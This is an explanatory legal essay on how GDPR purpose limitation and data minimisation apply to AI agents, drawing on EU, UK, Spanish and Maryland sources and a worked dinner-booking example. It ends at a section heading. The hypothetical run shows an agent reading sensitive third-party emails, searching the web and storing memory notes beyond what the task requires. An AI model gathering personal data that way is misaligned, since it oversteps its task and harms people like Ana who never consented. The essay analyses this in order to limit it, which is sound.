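# Purpose limitation for AI agents: keeping information gathering to the task

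## What agents gather and what the law means by purpose

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must decide at the outset what the information is for, and may not later use it in ways that are incompatible with that purpose. A clinic that takes a patient's address to post test results cannot rely on that purpose to pass the address to an insurer looking for customers. European lawmakers have kept much the same wording for the rule since the early 1980s, when most data about people was kept in registers and files designed for a known use.

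AI agents fit that picture poorly. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as search, email or databases. It also reads further sources on its own initiative to do its task better, which is called context gathering. The user typically states the purpose once, in a sentence, and the agent works out the rest. Whether purpose limitation can keep the reading to the task depends partly on software and partly on what the law means by a purpose.

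### How an agent works through a task

The AI company Anthropic defines agents, in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Typically, the model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, then drafts a plan, usually by splitting the request into smaller tasks. It then issues a tool call, a short structured command such as a mailbox search for a name, which ordinary software carries out. The result enters the context window as text. This window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. The model reads the result and either makes another call or stops, so the second lookup need not be known until the first has returned.

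In many earlier systems, a separate program picked out relevant passages before the model began. Anthropic describes a shift towards "just in time" retrieval, in which the agent holds only pointers (file paths, stored queries, web links) and loads the content when it seems useful. Folder names and timestamps help the agent judge what is worth opening, and each document it opens can lead it to others.

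Developers have an engineering reason to limit what agents gather, because models recall information less accurately as the context window fills up. Anthropic therefore advises them to aim for the smallest set of highly informative text that will do the job. This also helps protect privacy, but only up to a point. A two-line email about a friend's illness takes up almost no room and may be very informative, so the advice may not exclude it. An agent has also already read any document it discards as useless.

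Ordinary software, such as a payroll program, queries the tables that its developer named, so anyone who can read the code can list its sources. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI (2026) that traditional software typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, whereas an agent may generate different ways of reaching the same goal. An agent receives access instead of a list of sources. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, observes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that agents often need the user's own credentials to be of much use, and that some can view the user's screen and move the cursor. An agent with this access can open whatever the user can. The AEPD's examples include email accounts, internal discussions, meeting notes and customer databases, all of which hold information about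 people other than the user.

Test runs do not establish a complete list of sources either. According to the AEPD, a small variation, such as a delayed reply from another service, can send an agent down a different path. The regulator attributes this to poor control over the particular system rather than to agents in general; an organisation can prescribe some of the steps or restrict the services that an agent may call. The list of sources therefore stays open unless somebody restricts it, and doing so sacrifices some of the flexibility for which people use agents. A similar difficulty affects the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw meaningful boundaries around a system when it goes into use, and that this assumption becomes fragile once the system acts and adapts by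 itself.

A language model on its own remembers nothing between sessions, so developers add a memory store where the agent can save notes and retrieve them later. The AEPD distinguishes short-term memory, which serves a single run, from long-term memory, which carries over to later conversations and may include a continuously updated profile of the user. Organisations also keep activity logs to trace errors and attacks, but these can also capture prompts, inferences and details about people with no connection to the task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the connection between the collection of data and its defined purpose becomes looser as an agent's stored state accumulates.

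The AEPD warns against a "technological fog" around agents and suggests imagining a person in the agent's place. An office assistant who books a colleague's trip by reading the colleague's diary and contacting hotels raises the same questions of purpose and necessity as an agent that does so. The comparison is a good guide to what the law requires, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will read. The AEPD itself lists wider categories of data, additional people and new purposes among the possible complications.

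### The legal terms

The main legal text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the "data subject". Its definition of processing covers almost anything one can do with such data and lists retrieval and consultation as examples. An agent that opens an email about someone is therefore processing that person's data, even if it never repeats or acts on what it read.

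The controller is the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of the processing, and it is responsible for compliance. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD treats the agent itself as a means by which a controller carries out processing, not as a controller or processor. If a company buys an agent as a service, and the service handles the company's customer data for the company's purposes, the AEPD would regard the supplier as a processor.

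A controller also needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing: the data subject's consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or another party, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them. Even with a legal basis, a controller may not process special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the fact that the person has manifestly made the data public. Special category data covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person.

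### The rule and its neighbours

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR sets out purpose limitation. A controller must have "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" when it collects personal data (purpose specification), and it must not process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes" (compatible use). The GDPR lists factors for judging compatibility, and it treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *Principles of Data Protection* that the purpose is to be determined at the time of collection. An agent collects data at every tool call, often well after the user has typed the only statement of purpose that anyone will make.

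Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. This rule is separate from purpose limitation but depends on it, because it is hard to judge what is necessary for a vague purpose. The fullest official analysis of purpose limitation is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection. It calls purpose specification a prerequisite for the requirements on relevance, accuracy and retention.

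A restaurant booking shows how the rules differ. Suppose the restaurant takes a guest's telephone number in case the table becomes unavailable. Using the number to advertise a hotel would raise a purpose limitation problem. Demanding the guest's date of birth would breach data minimisation, because the booking does not need it. The restaurant also needs a legal basis for holding the number at all, and could probably rely on the guest's request for a table. Leaving the reservations book open on the counter would be a security failure under Article 5(1)(f). The restaurant must meet all of these duties. The Working Party stresses that a controller with a legal ground still needs a specified purpose.

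With agents, security is perhaps the easiest of these to mistake for purpose limitation, because both seem to be about access. A user who connects a mailbox to an assistant has authorised the assistant to open it. If the assistant then reads ten years of correspondence to choose a restaurant, a security audit might well find nothing wrong, even though most of the reading was irrelevant to the task. The security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current job needs, comes closer to purpose limitation.

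The rule predates the GDPR by more than a generation. The Working Party traces its elements to Council of Europe resolutions of 1973 and 1974 on electronic data banks, which already tied stored information to the purpose of storing it. Under the OECD Guidelines of 1980, organisations should specify their purposes no later than when they collect the data. Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 1981, made purpose limitation one of the essential principles of data protection. Both instruments ruled out uses incompatible with the stated purpose. Directive 95/46/EC brought the rule into EU law in 1995 and added the requirement that the purpose be explicit. National practice then diverged. Belgium in certain cases considered what the data subject could reasonably expect, while Germany and the Netherlands applied balancing tests. The GDPR replaced the Directive and kept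 the core wording.

That wording now differs slightly between the UK and the EU. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the version that the UK kept after leaving the EU, now specifies that the rule covers data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise". The addition is relevant to agents, which learn much of what they know about people from somebody else's files. In the EU, a reform package called the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline the rules for AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations on a final text were still to come.

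### Dinner with Ana

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "arrange dinner with Ana next week somewhere she will like". The ICO counts planning and booking social activities among the more advanced, near-term uses of agents. The request is innocent, but the assistant needs information about Ana, who does not use it and has not agreed to anything. The AEPD calls people in her position third parties. The GDPR uses the term more strictly, reserving it for outsiders to the processing and expressly excluding data subjects. The GDPR may well not apply to the user, since it exempts purely personal or household activity, but that does not settle whether it applies to the company that runs the assistant. If Ana were a client and the user were arranging the dinner for work, the user would find it hard to rely on the exemption.

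The assistant has access to the user's calendar, mailbox and browser. One plausible run goes like this:

1. It reads the calendar to find a free evening. The week also contains a hospital appointment and a meeting with a divorce lawyer. Is "arrange dinner" a specific enough purpose to show whether the assistant may read those entries, or only which evenings are free?

2. It searches the user's email for "Ana". The search returns several years of messages, including some in which other people discuss her. How much of this does the choice of a restaurant make necessary, and who could have said so before the search ran?

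3. In one message Ana mentions that she has coeliac disease, an illness that makes gluten harmful to her. This is health data, and so special category data. It is also the most useful fact in the mailbox, because without it the assistant might book a pasta restaurant. Does usefulness to Ana herself count for anything when she told a friend and not a software company?

4. The same search brings up a thread about Ana losing her job. The assistant could not tell what the thread contained until it had read it. One might argue that the news bears on the price of the restaurant. Does a fact fall within the task because it could improve the result, and if it does not, what should the assistant do with something it has already read?

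5. It looks Ana up on the web for hints about her taste in food. The Working Party held that purpose limitation continues to apply to personal data after publication, so the fact that her profiles are public does not end the matter. The query also sends information out: a search for her name together with "gluten-free" tells the search company something about her health. Which purpose covers a search about a person who has asked for nothing?

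6. It books a table and saves a note to long-term memory: Ana is coeliac, is out of work and likes Portuguese food. The task is over, but the note remains. May the assistant consult it for the next dinner? What if the user asks, some months later, which friends to recommend for a vacancy?

7. The provider of the assistant wants the record of the whole run, including the emails, to train future models. The AEPD cites the retraining of language models as an example of use for purposes unrelated to those of the original controller, while allowing that such processing may be legitimate. Is training compatible with arranging a dinner, and whose decision is it: the user's, the provider's or Ana's?

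## How specific the purpose has to be

Whether a step in the dinner run falls within its purpose depends first on how narrowly that purpose is stated. "Help the user" would cover nearly every step, while "find a restaurant with gluten-free food for Thursday" would cover only a few. The GDPR does not define the words "specified, explicit and legitimate", so the main guide to them is the 2013 opinion of the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party. The opinion is non-binding advice, and most of its examples come from shops, employers and public offices.

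### Specified, explicit and legitimate

A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show what kinds of processing it does and does not include. The Working Party expects the controller to be able to prove that it had worked this out by the time it collected the data. It says that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually not specific enough without more detail. All four can describe lawful activities, but "improving users' experience", for example, doesn't clearly rule out any use of customer data.

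How much detail a purpose needs depends on the context and the data. In one of the opinion's examples, a small boutique posts a paper catalogue to its 200 customers, tells them it will use their details for nothing else and lets them unsubscribe. That is specific enough. A large online retailer that uses complex analytics to target its offers must explain far more, including how it processes the data and which criteria it uses to profile customers, even though both shops could call their purpose marketing. The Working Party also warns that a long, legalistic statement can be counterproductive if it mostly consists of disclaimers.

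A user's request to an AI agent may be as simple as the catalogue, while the searches behind it are closer to the retailer's analytics. Since the Working Party looks at the context and the data, not at how simple the request sounds, a one-line purpose may not be specific enough for an agent even where it would be enough for a person.

To make a purpose explicit, the controller must express it in some intelligible form, so that its staff, its processors, the regulator and the data subjects all understand it in the same way. The controller can set it out in a notice to data subjects, a notification to the regulator or internal information for its data protection officer. Sometimes the context is enough. An employer that receives a CV for a vacancy need not explain that it will use the CV to assess the candidate, but it must say so if it also wants to use the CV for promotions or later vacancies.

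To be legitimate, a purpose needs a legal basis and must also comply with employment law, consumer law, the ban on discrimination and any other law that applies. In the Working Party's example, a business secretly gives larger discounts to customers with Asian surnames and tells people only that it may use loyalty card data for marketing. A precise notice would have revealed the scheme, but the scheme would still have been unlawful. Similarly, a manager who tells an agent, "Find out whether Ana is pregnant before I offer her the job," has given it a specific and explicit purpose, but one that is very likely illegitimate.

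A controller that states its purpose badly still cannot use personal data however it likes. The Working Party would determine the real purpose from the facts and from what data subjects could reasonably expect, treating the published statement as the main indicator but not as conclusive. Those facts would include an agent's activity log. If a travel assistant regularly opened staff appraisals, a regulator would have reason to ask whether travel was really the only purpose, or whether anyone had set a limit.

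### Breaking a broad purpose into parts

The Working Party accepts an overall purpose that covers several related operations, provided that the controller breaks it down. For example, processing a claim for a social benefit divides into verifying the claimant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. The public may need only the general description at first, but the controller needs the breakdown to apply the right safeguards to each part. The controller should not use a broad purpose to justify processing that is only remotely related to it.

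Laws on population registers often let authorities use the information for "any public task", which shows how broad an overall purpose can be. But these laws also specify in detail who may consult the register, in what situations and why. Those details provide the legal certainty that the general phrase lacks.

The best precedent for a general-purpose assistant is probably the Working Party's example of a retail bank, which tells clients in its terms that it processes data to provide "the financial services requested". The Working Party finds this clear enough for most clients, although the bank must define its purposes more precisely in its internal procedures. A supplier could argue with some force that "doing what the user requests" is just as clear, but a retail bank offers a limited range of services and its clients have a fair idea of what a loan application involves. There is no comparable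 list of what people ask an assistant to do. A bank also usually uses the data of the client who requested the service, whereas Ana has requested nothing.

### Product, deployment and task

People can state an agent's purpose at three levels. The supplier can state it for the product ("assist the user"). An organisation using the agent can state it for the deployment ("handle travel bookings for staff"). The user states it for a single task, as in the request for dinner with Ana.

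"Assist the user" fails the Working Party's test because, like "improving users' experience", it excludes almost nothing. Any document could help with some request, so a controller could not use the phrase to decide which sources to connect or how long to keep what the agent finds. A controller can use it to introduce a product, as a general phrase can introduce a population register, but must state more specific purposes under it.

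"Handle travel bookings for staff" is a much better purpose. The organisation can work out in advance that the agent needs diaries, the travel policy, passport details and past bookings, but not appraisals or sickness records. It can also foresee that some travellers will have dietary or mobility needs, and prepare for the special category data these involve. Under the test, it must identify the kind of processing the purpose includes, but need not predict each trip. A purpose this specific also makes it possible to recognise an out-of-scope request, such as arranging dinner with a friend, before the agent opens anything. It does not determine how much of a diary or mailbox the agent should read for one booking.

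The single task is narrower still, because it specifies a person, a week and a result, and ends when the table is booked. But "somewhere she will like" describes only the result, so the assistant could satisfy it by asking the user what Ana likes or by reading everything Ana has ever written to the user. The task therefore limits later uses of the data fairly well, but it is a rather poor limit on what the assistant reads in the first place.

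A travel deployment would exclude the dinner, so the table below uses a household equivalent for the middle level. The table lists some steps from the dinner run and some later uses, and shows whether each purpose covers them.

| Step | "Assist the user" | "Organise the user's social engagements" | "Arrange dinner with Ana next week somewhere she will like" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a free evening in the calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
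| Read the details of the hospital and lawyer entries | Yes | Unclear: they may show whether an appointment can move | No |
| Find Ana's message about coeliac disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the thread about her lost job | Yes | Unclear | Unclear: it may bear on the price |
| Keep a note of her diet for future dinners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggest her for a vacancy months later | Yes | No | No |
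| Train future models on the record of the run | Arguably | No | No |

Even when a step falls within the purpose, the controller still needs a legal basis, and the data must still be necessary. A step outside the purpose is not always unlawful, since the law allows some new uses of data.

Breaking the task into parts, as the Working Party suggests for benefit claims, leaves fewer unclear cells. Arranging the dinner means finding an evening, learning what Ana can eat and likes to eat, booking a table and telling her. Finding an evening requires the free and busy hours in the calendar, but not the names of the appointments. Learning what she can eat justifies searching the mailbox for messages from Ana about food, which is much narrower than searching for "Ana". No part requires the thread about her job, unless the user adds that the place should be cheap.

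Agents often produce such a breakdown unasked, because they tend to begin with a plan. The plan is a useful record because it is written before most of the information is collected. However, it is a weaker specification than it looks. The Working Party treats specification as an assessment by the controller, and an agent is only the controller's tool. An agent that can add parts to its plan during the run can also add one to justify reading almost any document ("check recent news about Ana to judge her mood"). Somebody has to decide beforehand which parts the agent may add.

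### What the ICO has said so far

An organisation that cannot predict what its agent will do has a reason to choose the broadest level. In January 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO, warned that organisations could set purposes too broadly to cover every operation an agent might perform. The warning appears in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI. Organisations must instead have and communicate a clear purpose for the information an agentic system uses, both in development and when the system collects it in operation.

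The ICO also wants a specified purpose for each stage of processing, because different stages involve different information. This lets an organisation see the scope of each activity, check that it complies with the law and produce evidence that it does. The ICO seems to mean broad phases, such as developing a system and using it, rather than individual tool calls. A purpose for each phase would stop "assist the user" from covering the training of future models. It would do less to limit what an agent gathers for the dinner, because the calendar check, the mailbox search and the web search all belong to the same phase. To give each of those its own purpose, an organisation would have to apply the ICO's reasoning to smaller steps than the ICO does.

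In the report's closing chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO describes the contents as "early-stage thinking" and tells readers not to treat them as guidance or as an explanation of what it expects. The duty to have a clear purpose still applies because it comes from the legislation, but the comments on stages and on overly broad purposes are better read as a sign of positions the ICO may take later.

The same chapter promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, and updated guidance on automated decisions. Neither had appeared in final form by mid-November 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described both as forthcoming. Regulations that took effect on 12 May require the ICO to prepare the code, and the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*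 (2026) gave the code's expected publication as later that year. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May, but that draft concentrates on the provisions specific to automated decisions and would not settle how to word an agent's purpose.

The ICO was also still collecting evidence, through a call on agentic AI that ran from 8 October to 20 November and had fairness and purpose limitation as one of its six themes. The call document sets out how the ICO currently reads the law but is not binding, and the responses will feed into the code, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Fairness and purpose limitation had the fewest requests for evidence of any theme, with three of the 30, compared with eight for transparency, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November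 20*. One of the three is for real examples of how organisations assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

Organisations can find the rule difficult despite the short list. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* includes purpose limitation among the challenges that emerged from an earlier call for evidence. The ICO does not seem inclined to relax the rule in response. As the call opened, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The advertising report similarly finds that agents create no new data protection requirements in that field but can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. Until the code is published, the 2013 tests remain the most detailed available.

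### The user's instruction as the purpose

If the product's purpose is too broad and the organisation cannot foresee every task, the user's typed instruction is an attractive candidate for the specified purpose. It meets some of the formal requirements better than many privacy notices do. It is written down and time-stamped before the first tool call, and it often names a person, a date and a result. The Working Party recommends written purposes partly because they let people compare what a controller does later with what it first set out to do. With an agent, a reviewer could make that comparison by checking each tool call in the activity log against the instruction. The instruction is also in plain language, which the Working Party accepts in clear cases. Using it as the purpose would spare the organisation from drafting one in advance that is broad enough to cover whatever users may later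 ask for.

The first objection is that a stated purpose can be ambiguous. The ICO points out that because language models accept ordinary sentences, people can describe tasks much less precisely than programmers have to, and a system may misinterpret them. "Somewhere she will like" might call for a decent guess or for an investigation of Ana's tastes, and the user may never have considered the difference. If only the agent's tool calls show which reading applies, the user, the provider and Ana did not share an understanding of the purpose when collection began.

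Ana's position is the harder problem because she never sees the instruction. That does not automatically disqualify the instruction as a statement of purpose, since the Working Party separates the duty to make a purpose explicit from the duty to inform the data subject. But the Working Party also includes data subjects among the people who should understand the purpose in the same way, and it falls back on their reasonable expectations when the stated purpose is unclear. The instruction is good evidence of what the user wants but very weak evidence of what Ana could expect. Her position is common, because most of what an agent finds in an inbox was written by someone other than its user.

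The Working Party expects the controller to consider what data it needs and to document the result. Typing a request is hardly an assessment of that kind, whoever turns out to be the controller. The ICO doubts that members of the public could apply or update a governance framework for agents without help, and it considers it unsuitable to leave them with the whole responsibility. For example, the manager's question about Ana's pregnancy is recorded, dated and narrow, so an agent that accepted every such instruction as a valid purpose would have to answer it.

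These objections apply when the instruction is the only statement of purpose. An instruction works much better inside a purpose the organisation has already specified, where it can narrow the scope but not widen it. The deployment purpose allows the travel agent to use diaries and past bookings. The instruction "Book Tom's train to Leeds on Tuesday" then limits it to Tom's diary and to Tuesday. If Tom asks for something outside travel, the agent should decline, or the organisation should specify a new purpose before the agent collects anything for it. The provider's own activities, such as keeping logs or training models, need separate purposes, because no reasonable reading of "book Tom's train" includes them.

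Consumer assistants are harder to fit into this scheme because there is no employer to write the middle layer. The provider would have to supply it, for instance by offering scheduling, shopping and correspondence as separate functions with different sources. Many stakeholders the ICO consulted favoured roughly this kind of control, letting a person or organisation choose in advance what an agent may access for a specific purpose. Others preferred to give agents wider access from the start, because context helps them perform better and personalise results. The dinner request alone draws on the calendar, the mailbox and the web, so an assistant with strictly separate functions would handle it clumsily.

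### "Keep an eye on anything important in my inbox"

People often give human assistants this instruction. It has no end date and mentions no person or event, so it lacks most of what made the dinner request look narrow. The agent has to read a message to tell whether it is important, so it will read all of them, including messages from people who first write to the user a year from now.

The instruction still confines the agent to the inbox, and "keep an eye on" suggests that the agent should only alert the user. Replying to messages, looking up their senders on the web or building a file on each correspondent would all go beyond the instruction. It lacks a test for picking out messages, but it makes the source clear, unlike the dinner request, which made only the result clear.

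An instruction to sort mail by importance is too vague, because "important" might cover a tax deadline, a friend's diagnosis or an awkward note from a colleague, and nobody could tell from the instruction which of them the user meant. Reading every message is not itself the problem, since a spam filter does that too and most people could say what a spam filter is for. To find out what the user considers important, the agent might examine whose messages the user answers fastest, which would produce a map of the user's relationships that the user never requested. The ICO warns that agents pursuing open-ended goals may draw on special category data in unexpected ways, even when the initial goal gives no hint of it. An agent sorting mail by importance would routinely draw on such data, because many people would call news of an illness important.

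On its own, then, the instruction probably fails the Working Party's test, because "important" is little more specific than "improving users' experience". The example of the large retailer suggests stating the criteria as a remedy. Before it starts, the agent could propose a list: messages that need an answer by a certain date, changes to bookings, unpaid bills and anything from the children's school. It could add that it will only send alerts, will keep no notes about senders and will stop after three months unless the user renews the request. Once the user has confirmed or corrected the list, somebody else could check the purpose, provided that the organisation behind the agent permits this kind of monitoring.

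The user might fairly object that a list can't include what they have not thought of, such as a safety recall for a car seat, and that this worry is why people ask for this kind of help. A criterion based on consequences would catch some of these cases, for example any message where a week's delay could cost the user money or put someone in danger. The agent would still have to use judgement, but two people reading the same message would often agree on whether it qualifies, and a reviewer could test the agent's alerts against the criterion. It would not meet the Working Party's ideal of a purpose that leaves no doubt about its meaning, though few purposes more complicated than the boutique's catalogue would. However the purpose is worded, the agent has to open every message to find the few that qualify.

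## What counts as necessary for the task

An agent that watches an inbox has to open every message, but in most tasks an agent can choose how much to read. Even a well-drafted purpose, such as the request for dinner with Ana, doesn't specify how much that should be. Data minimisation governs the choice by limiting personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

### Helpful, relevant or necessary

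A developer could give an agent any of three standards for deciding whether to open a source. The loosest allows any source that might help. A stricter one allows only relevant sources, meaning those that bear on a decision the task involves. The strictest allows only sources the agent could not reasonably do the task without.

Nearly any source an agent has not opened meets the standard of "might help", because the agent is uncertain what it contains. Relevance depends on the source's content, which the agent often learns only by reading it. Necessity depends on the alternatives, so even a highly relevant message is unnecessary if the agent could have learned the same thing from less information.

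In the dinner example, an unopened email from Ana with the subject "Some news" might help. Her remark that she likes Portuguese food is relevant but not necessary, because she would enjoy plenty of other restaurants. The assistant has to know whether she can eat gluten, but it may not need her email to find out, because the user may already know.

The GDPR's minimisation rule requires data to be necessary as well as relevant, and it does not mention possible usefulness. Data must also be "adequate", which sets a lower limit. An assistant that booked the pasta restaurant without checking what Ana could eat would have read too little.

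### The Court of Justice on necessity

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained the word "necessary" in two cases, neither involving AI agents. The more recent is *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025). SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made every customer tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, reasoning that addressing customers by title was accepted practice in correspondence. Mousse challenged that decision before France's Council of State, which referred the question to the CJEU.

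The Court first considered whether the contract with the customer could justify asking for a title. For that, the data must be objectively indispensable, not just useful, to an integral part of the service, and the company must be able to show that it could not achieve the main object of the contract without the data. The Court accepted that selling rail travel involves writing to customers politely, but SNCF Connect could use a generic greeting, which the CJEU's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), describes as "a workable and less intrusive solution". The company seemed to use such greetings already, and a customer who ticked the wrong title could still travel.

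That last observation suggests that an agent can test whether it needs a fact by asking whether the task would fail if the fact were wrong. A wrong title makes no difference to a train journey, but a wrong belief about gluten could make Ana ill. A wrong belief about her job might lead the agent to choose a slightly expensive restaurant, but the dinner would probably still go well.

SNCF Connect also argued that it needed to know customers' gender for night trains, which have carriages reserved for one gender, and for helping disabled passengers. The Court replied that the company could limit the question to customers who wanted those services. An agent can similarly wait to gather information until it needs it. It needs the names of the user's appointments only if every evening is full and one of them has to move.

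The other possible justification was the company's legitimate interests. Data is not necessary for those interests if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that interfere less with people's rights. The company and the French government wanted the Court to take national customs into account, but it refused. By the same reasoning, a provider could hardly prove that reading whole mailboxes is necessary by pointing out that every other assistant does it. An opt-out would not help either, because the Court ruled that a person's right to object has no bearing on whether the processing is necessary, as reported in *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The Council of State has since found against the compulsory title, according to Particle News' *France’s Council of State Prohibits Mandatory Use of Mr or Ms*.

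In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU distinguished useful data processing from necessary processing. Meta linked Facebook accounts with data about the same people's use of its other services and of outside websites and apps. The Court agreed that personalised content is useful to users but, subject to the German court's findings, did not consider it necessary for offering them a social network. If a contract covers several services that a company can perform independently, the Court assesses necessity separately for each one. A company therefore could not use an assistant's restaurant function to justify what the calendar function reads. The controller must also prove that it collected the data for a specified purpose and processed it lawfully.

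A provider could fairly reply that these companies added personalisation to services that worked without it, whereas the user of a dinner assistant asked for a place that Ana would like. Some information about her tastes is integral to that request. But the contract justification covers only contracts to which the data subject is a party, and Ana has no contract with the provider, so the provider would more likely have to rely on legitimate interests for her data. It would then have to show that the reading was strictly necessary, and Ana's interests and reasonable expectations could still override the provider's interests.

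Both judgments interpret "necessary" in the legal bases for processing, where the word serves a different purpose than in the minimisation rule. But the Court says that courts must examine the two together, and there is little reason to think that "necessary" is looser in one than in the other.

The Meta judgment also bears on how an agent loads email. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and cannot separate the items at the time, the CJEU applies the ban on processing special category data to the whole block if a single item is sensitive and no exception applies. The ban covers sensitive information about any person, whether or not they use the service, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*. Loading everything that mentions Ana would risk bringing hundreds of harmless messages under the ban along with the one about her illness. An assistant can usually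 avoid this, because mail software can filter by sender and keyword before the model receives any text.

### Maryland and the service the consumer requested

Most US state privacy laws let a business collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, according to JD Supra's *Maryland’s New Approach to Data Minimization Creates Unique Compliance Issues*. A disclosed purpose as broad as "assist the user" would therefore impose few limits. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 October 2025 and has applied to processing since 1 April 2026, instead requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to providing or maintaining a specific product or service that the consumer requested. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* points out that a company that collects more than this cannot comply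 simply by rewriting its disclosures.

The Maryland test suits agents quite well for the user's own data, because an agent starts from a request. Arranging a dinner is a specific service, and the user's hospital appointment has little to do with it. A provider might argue that the user requested the whole assistant, and that it works better with more information. The word "specific" counts against that argument, though Bloomberg Government expects that only enforcement will clarify how far the Act's stricter provisions reach.

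Collecting Ana's data is much harder to justify. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, the request must come from "the consumer to whom the data pertains". Ana has requested nothing, so on a literal reading a company covered by the Act could not collect her messages for somebody else's dinner. Data about her illness has even stronger protection, because a business may collect consumer health data only where this is strictly necessary for something that the same person requested. The literal reading may go too far, since it would also cause trouble for an ordinary email service, which stores messages from people who have no account with it. A court might therefore look for a narrower reading.

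The Act also excludes people acting in an employment context and publicly available information, so the assistant's search of Ana's public profiles might fall outside it, even though EU purpose limitation still applies to those profiles. It covers businesses that handled the data of at least 35,000 Marylanders in the previous year, or at least 10,000 if they made more than 20% of their revenue from selling personal data. Inside Privacy's *The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Set to Reshape the State Privacy* notes exceptions for preventing fraud, for security and for internal operations that consumers would reasonably anticipate. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each, and repeated ones up to $25,000.

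According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General, a business can determine what is reasonably necessary by considering what a reasonable consumer would expect it to do with the data. The CJEU considers expectations later, when it weighs the company's interests against the individual's. If people get used to assistants that read everything, Maryland's standard might loosen without any change in its wording, while in the EU a claim of necessity would still fail if there were a less intrusive way to do the task.

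The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1365* (2025) proposed to loosen the wording by limiting collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" and deleting the link to the product or service requested. The Attorney General's guidance still gives the original standard.

### One name or the whole guest list

The AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, gives the most concrete official advice on minimisation for agents in its February 2026 guidance. The guidance does not cover household use, so it applies more directly to an employer's travel agent than to the dinner, but the same methods would work for both.

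In the AEPD's main example, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list and look for the name, which would also expose everyone else on it, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD also mentions "zero-knowledge" strategies, cryptographic techniques for proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. All three methods give the same answer, so under the CJEU's test it would be hard to call the download necessary unless the organiser was unlikely to reply in time.

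According to the AEPD, minimisation depends on how the organisation designs the work and what instructions it gives, whether a person or an agent does the checking. An agent may still be more inclined to download the list, because that takes one tool call, while asking the organiser means writing a message and waiting. The AEPD says agents can meet the minimisation rule if their designers ensure that, by default, they do not use "brute force" on data volume to be effective. It wants organisations to define which services and repositories an agent may use for each kind of processing. It calls this the "need to know" principle, a term from the handling of classified information.

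Minimisation applies to the processing as a whole and to each operation within it. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically. The agent uses both the text of a reply and the recipient's name, but it can check the grammar without the name and send the message without analysing the text. For the dinner, the restaurant needs to know that one guest requires a gluten-free meal, but not Ana's name or diagnosis. The invitation to Ana needs her address and the time, but not a note about her diet.

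A human assistant who writes a reply can hardly avoid seeing both the text and the name. Software can separate them fairly easily, so a carefully built agent might expose less personal data than the person it replaces. The AEPD similarly suggests that agents could handle sensitive data without showing it to human staff.

The AEPD says that without controls, an agent's reasoning may drift into collecting too much data. It suggests controlling which tools the agent can call and how often, filtering the terms of each request to limit the amount and type of data returned, and using circuit breakers that stop a run when the agent begins to access data on a large scale. A numerical limit is easy to check but is a poor measure of necessity. A limit of 20 look-ups would allow 20 unnecessary ones, and might stop an agent before it makes a necessary one.

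### When an action is for a purpose

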